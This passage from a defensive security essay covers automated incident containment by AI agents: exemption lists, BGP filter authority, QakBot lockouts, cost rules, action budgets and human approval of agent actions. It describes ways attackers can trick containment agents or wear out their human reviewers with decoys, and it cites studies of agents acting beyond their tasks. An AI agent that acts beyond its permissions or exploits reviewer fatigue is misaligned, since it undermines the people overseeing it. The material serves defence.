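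Exempting an emergency account from automated containment is risky because the account is so powerful. Microsoft reports that attackers create dormant, highly privileged accounts to get back into a network. Emergency accounts have the same traits, so an attacker's account could pass for one if the company exempted accounts by name or by those traits. The company should instead list each emergency account by its internal ID.

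Since nobody should normally be using the emergency accounts, the company can treat every successful login as urgent and page two people at once, without disabling the account. The responders can ask the account's custodians whether they logged in. If they didn't, the responders can disable that account and use the other emergency account for the recovery. The company also has to exempt both accounts from any lockout rule in the login service, because an exemption list in the security product won't affect that rule.

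### Standards that tie a filter to the owner of an address

Internet providers faced a related problem long before language-model agents. A network under attack may want its provider to drop the unwanted traffic before it arrives, but if providers accepted these requests from anyone, a company could use them to take a competitor offline.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which address ranges they can deliver traffic to. IETF's *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules*, from the body that publishes internet standards, lets them send traffic filters the same way. A filter can describe traffic by its source, destination, port and other properties, and ask the receiving network to drop it. By default, a router accepts a filter only if it meets three conditions:

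1. The filter names a destination range.
2. It comes from the same originator as the best route to that destination.
3. No other neighbouring network has announced a route to a smaller part of that range.

The second condition allows only the network that already receives the traffic to request that it be dropped. That network could discard the packets on arrival anyway, so honouring the request takes nothing from anyone else. The third condition protects someone who uses part of the range through a different network. Routers must repeat the checks whenever the routes change, which handles reassigned addresses better than a manually updated inventory does.

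Suppose the company announces the range that contains its gateway and web server. It can send its provider this filter:

```
source 203.0.113.7, destination WEB-12: drop
```

The filter is valid because the company owns the destination. The provider never checks whether the company has authority over 203.0.113.7, and doesn't need to, because the filter affects only traffic to the company. If 203.0.113.7 belongs to a customer, that customer loses access to the company's website but can still reach every other site.

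The company has no such right to demand that the provider drop everything from 203.0.113.7, regardless of destination. That filter names no destination, so it fails the first condition. A provider can choose to accept such filters, but the standard then drops the other two conditions as well, and nothing ties the request to the owner of an address. The network that owns 203.0.113.7 does have authority over it, but the network's owner may be slow to respond or may be the attacker. Authority over an address also doesn't ensure that the evidence against it is sound. The hosting companies that took Tor relays offline had the right to do so, but they relied on false complaints.

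These conditions also don't protect the company from its own automation. If the attacker tricks the automation into requesting a filter for all traffic to 192.0.2.1, the provider will see that the request comes from the address's rightful owner and cut off the gateway. The company needs its own protected list to prevent that.

Inside a single network, even the link between filter and route is weaker. *Revised Validation Procedure for BGP Flow Specifications*, by Uttaro, Alcaide and colleagues, relaxes the second condition so that a central controller can send filters to all of an operator's routers. One reason they give is that security operations centres need to respond to attacks without working out which border router handles each route. The routers trust filters from inside their own network, so an internal system could send a rogue one, as Uttaro and colleagues acknowledge. A containment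 agent with access to the controller could do the same.

BLACKHOLE is a simpler signal, for use when a flood of traffic to one address threatens to overwhelm a whole network. The operator announces that address to a neighbouring network with a tag asking it to discard everything sent there. This makes the address unreachable, as the attacker intended, but keeps the rest of the network running. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) requires that, between directly connected networks, the sender is authorised to announce a range that includes the address and the receiver has agreed to honour the tag on that connection. It recommends making the blackholed range as small as possible, normally a single address.

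BGP itself can't enforce this. King and colleagues warn that a network passing an announcement along could add the tag without permission and make the address unreachable. When developers of BIRD, a program that runs on routers, discussed a simple switch for the feature, Snijders (2016) asked in *BLACKHOLE community RFC7999* how the software would know whether a neighbour was authorised. He thought the operator still had to write the filters. BKNIX, an internet exchange where networks connect to each other, lets its members blackhole only single addresses from their own range (*Blackholing*).

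Operators were still working out the details in 2026. On a mailing list for network operators, ytti (2026) agreed with a proposal to accept a blackhole only inside address ranges that a public registry of signed records authorises the customer to announce. DOTS, another set of internet standards, lets an organisation ask a protection service for help against a flood of traffic. The service should also check that the organisation is entitled to make requests for the addresses it names.

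### Hiding on a protected machine

If the company's automation never acts on machines on the protected list, an intruder who works out which machines are listed will want to get onto one. *Reports Point to Domain Controllers as Prime Ransomware Targets* (THE Journal, 2025) describes an attack on a small manufacturer in which intruders stole an administrator's credentials, logged in to the domain controller and began changing its security policies. Microsoft's product detected the attack and intervened, but if domain controllers had been on a protected list, the intruders could have continued until a person responded.

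The company should therefore pair each exemption with another response. For WEB-12, automation could block its connections to the internal servers and leave the website running. For svc-backup, it could refuse logins from everywhere except the storage server. Where no narrower action exists, it could at least page an analyst immediately and give protected machines priority in the queue. As the list of exemptions grows, analysts become less likely to answer those pages quickly.

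A list also goes out of date. Agent-Lock copies its asset registry from the company's inventory every hour and caches the tiers for up to 60 minutes, so a machine that became a domain controller at noon could still count as an ordinary server until almost two o'clock. Treating unknown machines as critical doesn't help, because this machine is in the registry, but with the wrong tier. A fixed list can also miss a machine that has become important because another one failed. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) therefore simulates each action first, for instance to avoid isolating the only working DNS server.

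*SecODD* (2026), which proposes limiting automated defence to conditions declared in advance, describes a related mistake in an invented scenario. An agent sees many files being renamed on a critical server, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, but nobody had added the migration to the information the agent relied on. The paper recommends giving the agent less authority whenever records of approved changes are missing, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment. An intruder could try to exploit these precautions by interrupting the feed of change records, which could make the agent less likely to contain a real attack, or by filing a false change record, which could make real ransomware look like a migration.

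An intruder may also alter the list. Microsoft lets anyone with the Security Administrator role or higher add exclusions, so an intruder who stole such an account could exclude the address range they were working from. That would attract less attention than switching the product off. The intruder could also remove the gateway from the list before sending the forged header in record A.

Addington has staff review and approve each change to the rules, and Agent-Lock records which version of the rules it used for every decision. The company should be just as careful with changes to the inventory, which more people can usually edit. A second person could approve any change that adds or removes protection, and someone outside the security team's administrators could receive a notice. Temporary exclusions could expire after a few days, so that a forgotten one doesn't give attackers a permanent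 place to hide.

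## How can damage be limited when the checks let a harmful action through?

An attacker can use automated containment to harm a company without faking any evidence. For example, the attacker can run real malware on WEB-12 so that automation isolates the server, which takes the public website offline. The attacker can also enter wrong passwords until the login service locks people's accounts.

Endorsement and corroboration can't prevent this, because both work by finding errors in the evidence, and this evidence has none. The device ID came from the endpoint service, and WEB-12 is running the malware. A second source would correctly confirm that the malware contacted 203.0.113.7. More sources would only make the company more confident in a decision that helps the attacker.

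An attacker benefits from triggering the company's automation when it can do more than the attacker can. Someone who can only upload a file to WEB-12 might get the whole server isolated, and someone who can't log in to any account might get thousands of them locked. An intruder with full control of WEB-12 would gain little this way, because they could switch the website off themselves.

### The QakBot lockouts of 2017

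*QakBot Banking Trojan Causes Massive Active Directory Lockouts* (2017), by IBM's security research group X-Force, describes how malware that stole from business bank accounts also locked hundreds to thousands of users out of their companies' networks in quick succession. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing users and logins on a company network. Employees who were locked out couldn't get into their own computers or the company's servers.

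QakBot spread by trying to log in to other machines. It took usernames from the domain controller when it could and otherwise used a built-in list. As passwords, it tried the username itself, the username spelled backwards and entries from another list. Some companies had set Active Directory to lock an account after a certain number of wrong passwords, and QakBot made enough wrong guesses to trigger the lockout.

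The login services recorded real failures against the right account names. The researchers told Threatpost that QakBot's lockouts were only a side effect, but an attacker could easily cause them on purpose. If five wrong passwords lock an account for 30 minutes, an attacker can keep 2,000 accounts locked with 10,000 guesses every half hour, or about six a second.

Attackers may be able to make newer security products cut off a company's own access, as they can with simple lockout rules. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes attackers who do this by setting off high-confidence detections. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, the researcher got Microsoft Defender to disable every Active Directory identity, including the domain administrators.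 That account is second-hand, and the attack was a demonstration.

Companies can prevent many lockouts by containing the source of the guesses instead of the accounts. If one laptop fails to log in to 50 accounts, the failures are much stronger evidence against the laptop than against the 50 people. The login service can refuse that laptop and leave the accounts working everywhere else. This works less well when many people share one address, as they do behind the gateway. IBM X-Force also advised companies to stop workstations from connecting to each other where possible, which would have blocked many of QakBot's login attempts.

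### When is containment worth the outage?

A common rule for deciding whether to act compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the target is compromised, L the loss that containment would prevent if it is, and W the loss from containing a healthy target. The company should act when

```
p × L > (1 − p) × W
```

Suppose the website earns 5,000 dollars an hour, and an analyst will review the isolation of WEB-12 after four hours, so W is 20,000 dollars. An intruder left alone for those four hours would do 8,000 dollars of damage. Under this rule, the company should isolate the server whenever p is above 71 percent. With real malware on the server, p might be 99 percent, and the result isn't close:

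```
0.99 × 8,000 = 7,920   >   0.01 × 20,000 = 200
```

But the website is offline whether or not the malware is real. The rule counts the outage only when the target is healthy, so as p approaches 1, the outage almost disappears from the calculation. To correct this, let O be the cost of the outage when the target really is compromised:

```
p × (L − O) > (1 − p) × W
```

Here O is also $20,000, so L − O is negative and no amount of evidence would justify isolating WEB-12. O should include only the extra outage, because the company must eventually take the server down to clean it anyway, perhaps at night when few customers notice.

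The table compares three cases. In each, p is 99 percent and the outage cost is the same whether or not the server is compromised, so the net benefit is p × L − O.

| Action and situation | Loss prevented | Outage cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate WEB-12, which holds nothing sensitive | $8,000 | $20,000 | −$12,080 |
| Block only its connections to internal servers | $7,000 | $500 | $6,430 |
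| Isolate WEB-12 when the intruder could steal customers' payment data | $500,000 | $20,000 | $475,000 |

An attacker can also influence the estimate of L. Someone who wants WEB-12 offline would run something that looks like ransomware rather than a quiet cryptocurrency miner. The company should therefore base L mainly on what the server holds and can reach, which it can record in advance, and less on how alarming the alert is.

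Some research on automated response leaves out O. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) treats response as a game in which the defender has a fixed number of actions and must decide when to use each. The final action blocks all outside access to the gateway, which also cuts off the customers. The defender is penalized for an action only if no intrusion is under way, and earns a positive reward for every action taken during an intrusion.

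The game is also zero-sum, so whatever the defender gains, the attacker loses. This fits an intruder who wants to stay hidden, and the model lets that intruder adapt to the defender's strategy. But the model can't represent an attacker who wants the gateway blocked, because it always treats blocking the gateway during an intrusion as a loss for the attacker.

### Counting every outage in a practice network

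In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) penalized defenders for every outage, including outages of compromised machines. They built a network of 37 virtual machines, with simulated employees who sent email and opened files, and ran an automated attacker against it for two hours at a time. A defender could shut a machine down, or block its traffic to other parts of the network for half the penalty.

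The researchers compared four automatic defenders. One did nothing, and another followed a simple rule of acting against whatever an alert named. The other two had learned in a simulator, one of them with occasional false and missing alerts. Five people with experience of reading logs also played the defender. The attacker either went straight for the payroll machine or explored more widely. The table gives average total scores with the simulated employees present, and lower is better.

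| Defender | Attacker heading for payroll | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained agent that practised with errors | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker heading for payroll, every automatic defender that acted did worse than the one that did nothing. The trained agent halved the damage from the attack, from 2,883 to 1,435, but the outages it caused added 11,770. The agent that had practised with errors acted less often and did better, but the attack would have had to do about 3.4 times as much damage for that agent to beat doing nothing on average.

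The people did about as well as the inactive defender against this attacker and far better than every automatic defender against the other attacker. Only five people took part, so the exact averages don't mean much. The costs also depend on ratings from 1 to 5 assigned by someone outside the research team, who gave office computers the top rating for availability. The attacker's first machine was mistakenly left without a monitoring agent, so no defender could remove the attacker completely.

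Still, the study is good evidence that automatic containment can do more harm than the attack it stops. One likely reason is that both available actions were blunt and neither could undo an earlier one, so a mistake in the first ten minutes kept causing harm until the end.

### Smaller and shorter actions

An attacker who wants to cause an outage gains less if the company contains only the part of a machine or account that the attack uses. This narrower action disrupts the company less, but it also leaves a real intruder with more options.

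| Narrower action | What ordinary users lose | What an intruder may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Block one port, for example the one that WEB-12 uses for remote logins to other servers | Remote administration from WEB-12 | Any attack that uses a port the website needs |
| End one session and cancel its token | Unsaved work in that session | The password, and so the ability to log in again |
| Force a new login with a second factor | About a minute | Access, if the intruder also controls the user's phone |

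A forced login doesn't suit svc-backup, because a program can't answer a prompt on a phone. A narrow action is also sometimes the wrong choice. If the malware on WEB-12 is infecting visitors, the company should take the website down, even though the attacker may have wanted that.

Automatic expiry ends a wrong block even if nobody notices it. An infected machine shouldn't simply reconnect, so if the isolation of WEB-12 expires before an analyst has checked the server, automation could switch to the narrower block, which still keeps it off the internal network. The website would then return after a fixed time, whatever the attacker does.

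Staged escalation means trying the least disruptive action first and moving to a stronger one only if the attack continues. Hammar and Stadler's defender does this in a fixed order that ends at the gateway block. For WEB-12, automation might block 203.0.113.7, then the connections to internal servers, then the malicious program, and only then isolate the server. But an attacker who wants the server isolated can keep attacking noisily until that happens. The automated steps should therefore stop before any that cause serious outages.

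All of this assumes that the company can undo an action, so it should test that ability before an incident. Each month, staff could isolate a spare laptop, release it, and record how long that took. They should also practice with the accounts and tools that would still work after a harmful containment, such as the emergency accounts.

The company also needs to confirm that each command worked. Nyberg and colleagues found that some of their defenders' commands never ran, for instance because a queue was full, but the defenders treated them as successful. In an early version of the network, the simulated employees turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down.

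### Keeping monitoring and logins reachable

A containment action can also remove information the defender needs for the next decision. In the first version of Nyberg and colleagues' network, blocking a machine cut it off from the rest of the network, including the part that collected alerts. The monitoring agent on the blocked machine could no longer report, so the defender couldn't see what happened there. The same connection carried the defender's commands, so the defender also couldn't order the machine to shut down. The researchers fixed this by leaving the path to the monitoring servers open.

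They had also planned to let defenders remove user accounts. They dropped the idea because the attacker usually took over the main administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine.

A company can check for such side effects before it acts. Software takes a map of the network, removes whatever the proposed action would cut, and tests two conditions:

```
every contained machine can still reach:   monitoring and management
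every other machine can still reach:       monitoring and at least one login server
```

The map has to include every containment action already in force. Suppose the company has two login servers. Isolating either one alone passes the test, but isolating the second while the first is offline fails. If two agents check at the same moment, each may find the other server working and isolate its own. Containment requests therefore have to go through one program that handles them one at a time.

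A map can be out of date, so the company should run a live test after a containment action, such as logging in from a test machine in each office, and undo the action if the test fails. An intruder who controls WEB-12 could try to exploit this by stopping its endpoint agent from reporting, so that the silence looks like a side effect and triggers an automatic end to the isolation. Only failures on other machines should trigger the automatic reversal, and an analyst should review silence from a contained machine.

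### What an action budget guarantees

Even small, reversible actions can add up, which is why Agent-Lock and similar designs use action budgets. Suppose automation may take at most five actions in any hour, each action expires after two hours, and each costs at most 1,000 dollars an hour while it lasts. At any moment, the only actions in force are those from the previous two hours, so

```
actions in force  ≤  5 per hour × 2 hours       =  10
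running loss      ≤  10 × 1,000 dollars an hour  =  10,000 dollars an hour
```

This limit does not depend on the evidence, so it holds however thoroughly the attacker has deceived the company. But if the company's counter resets on the hour, an attacker can trigger five actions just before ten o'clock, five more before eleven and another five before noon. All 15 could be in force at once, and the limit would be 15,000 dollars an hour. Limiting the number of actions in every 60-minute period prevents this. The renewal of an expired action also has to count as a new action.

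The budget limits the rate of loss but doesn't cap the total. An attacker who keeps it at its limit all day could still cost the company $240,000, so the automation should stop and call someone once the budget has been at its limit for an hour or two.

The bound also fails if an outage of some target costs more than the assumed maximum. If one of the ten is a server whose outage costs 50,000 dollars an hour, the running loss could reach 59,000 dollars an hour. The company could set the budget in dollars instead of actions, so that an expensive target uses up more of it. But the cost of losing several targets isn't always the sum of their separate costs. Losing either of two login servers may cost almost nothing, while losing both stops the whole company. The budget can't detect this, but the reachability check can.

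An attacker can also use up the budget on purpose. Renting five addresses costs very little, and an obvious attack from each would go like this:

```
09:00–09:04   five rented addresses attack WEB-12        5 blocks, none left
09:05         the intruder reaches a finance laptop      no isolation
10:00         the first block leaves the hourly count    1 action available
```

The intruder has 55 minutes on the laptop, which is longer than the average intruder needs to move to another machine. The intruder can also send another decoy at ten o'clock. Ptacek and Newsham described much the same attack in 1998, in which forged addresses could use up a router's limited space for filters.

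Separate budgets for outside addresses, machines and accounts would stop the rented addresses from using up the budget for isolating machines. To exhaust that budget, the attacker would have to infect several laptops, which is harder and more likely to attract attention. The company could also keep one or two actions in reserve for cases where containment would prevent the most damage, though an attacker might imitate those as well. When a budget runs out, which is itself a sign that something unusual is happening, automation should page an analyst who can extend it.

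### Should a person approve the action?

The Australian Signals Directorate's official guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to require human approval before agents take high-impact actions. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should classify actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse.

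The agencies also advise that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. Stopping is the safe choice for most agents, but a containment agent that stops leaves the intruder free to continue, so the company has to decide in advance what happens while the agent waits. The agencies also say that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, read literally, would rule out most containment. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging. It called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but still asked for approval points, reversible actions and a way to halt the agent.

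One argument against requiring approval is that it slows the response. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* points out that intruders work in the time between the alert and an authorised action. An analyst may spend that time switching between consoles, and the article cites a Microsoft and Omdia survey in which security teams used an average of 10.9. It recommends taking people out of the decision where speed matters most. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which covers systems that collect logs and run playbooks, says automated response can match the speed of automated attacks. It also warns that a badly configured playbook may isolate ordinary users.

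The other problem is reviewer fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an agent that requests approval for five actions a day with one that requests it for 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit, so the agent that asks more often may be less safe. An attacker can use decoys to exhaust a reviewer's attention as easily as an action budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

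Studies of people who use AI agents support this concern. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote their own rules about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. Agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. Security analysts have more training than the people in these studies and more reason to be suspicious, but they also work at night and see many false alarms.

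The five people in Nyberg and colleagues' study are better evidence for human judgement, because they beat every automatic defender that acted. They read the alerts and chose the actions themselves rather than approving an agent's proposals, so their results support giving people the evidence more than they support adding an approval step.

A company can avoid some of the delay by letting automation take a narrow, expiring action at once and asking a person only about the wider one. Blocking WEB-12's internal connections costs 500 dollars over four hours, so keeping the block in place during a 15-minute wait for an analyst costs about 31 dollars in lost service. If nobody answers, automation can apply the decision rule, which would leave the website running in the ordinary case but isolate the server if payment data was at risk.

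### What the approver needs to see

An approval prompt might read "Isolate WEB-12? Confirmed malware." The malware is real, so an analyst who checks for it will approve. The prompt leaves out the harm the outage would cause, which is what the attacker is counting on. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that an agent's action may not contain the information needed to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Of these, 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough, typically because they showed a command without its effect.

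A more useful request for WEB-12 might look like this:

```
Proposed       isolate WEB-12
Evidence       update.exe is running there (link to the original record)
Who wrote it   program name: the attacker; device ID: the endpoint service
Who loses      website visitors, about 5,000 dollars an hour
Already done   09:05, blocked connections from WEB-12 to internal servers
If we wait     the intruder keeps WEB-12 but can't reach internal servers
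To reverse     release command, tested 3 days ago, took 2 minutes
Budget         4 of 5 isolations used, all in the last 4 minutes
```

Ordinary code, not a language model, should fill in these lines from the inventory, the logs and the budget counter. The last line might make the analyst suspect decoys, which no single alert would reveal. The line about reversal follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. As in APPA, the approval should cover only the exact action on the screen.

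An analyst adds little by reading the agent's conclusion and agreeing with it. The analyst could instead open the original record and choose between isolation, the narrower block and no action before seeing the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, so the company should reserve it for the few actions that could cause a serious outage. To check that the reviews still work, the company could occasionally insert a test request that a careful analyst would reject, such as isolating the second login server while the first is offline. If analysts start approving these, the company is probably asking them for approval too often.
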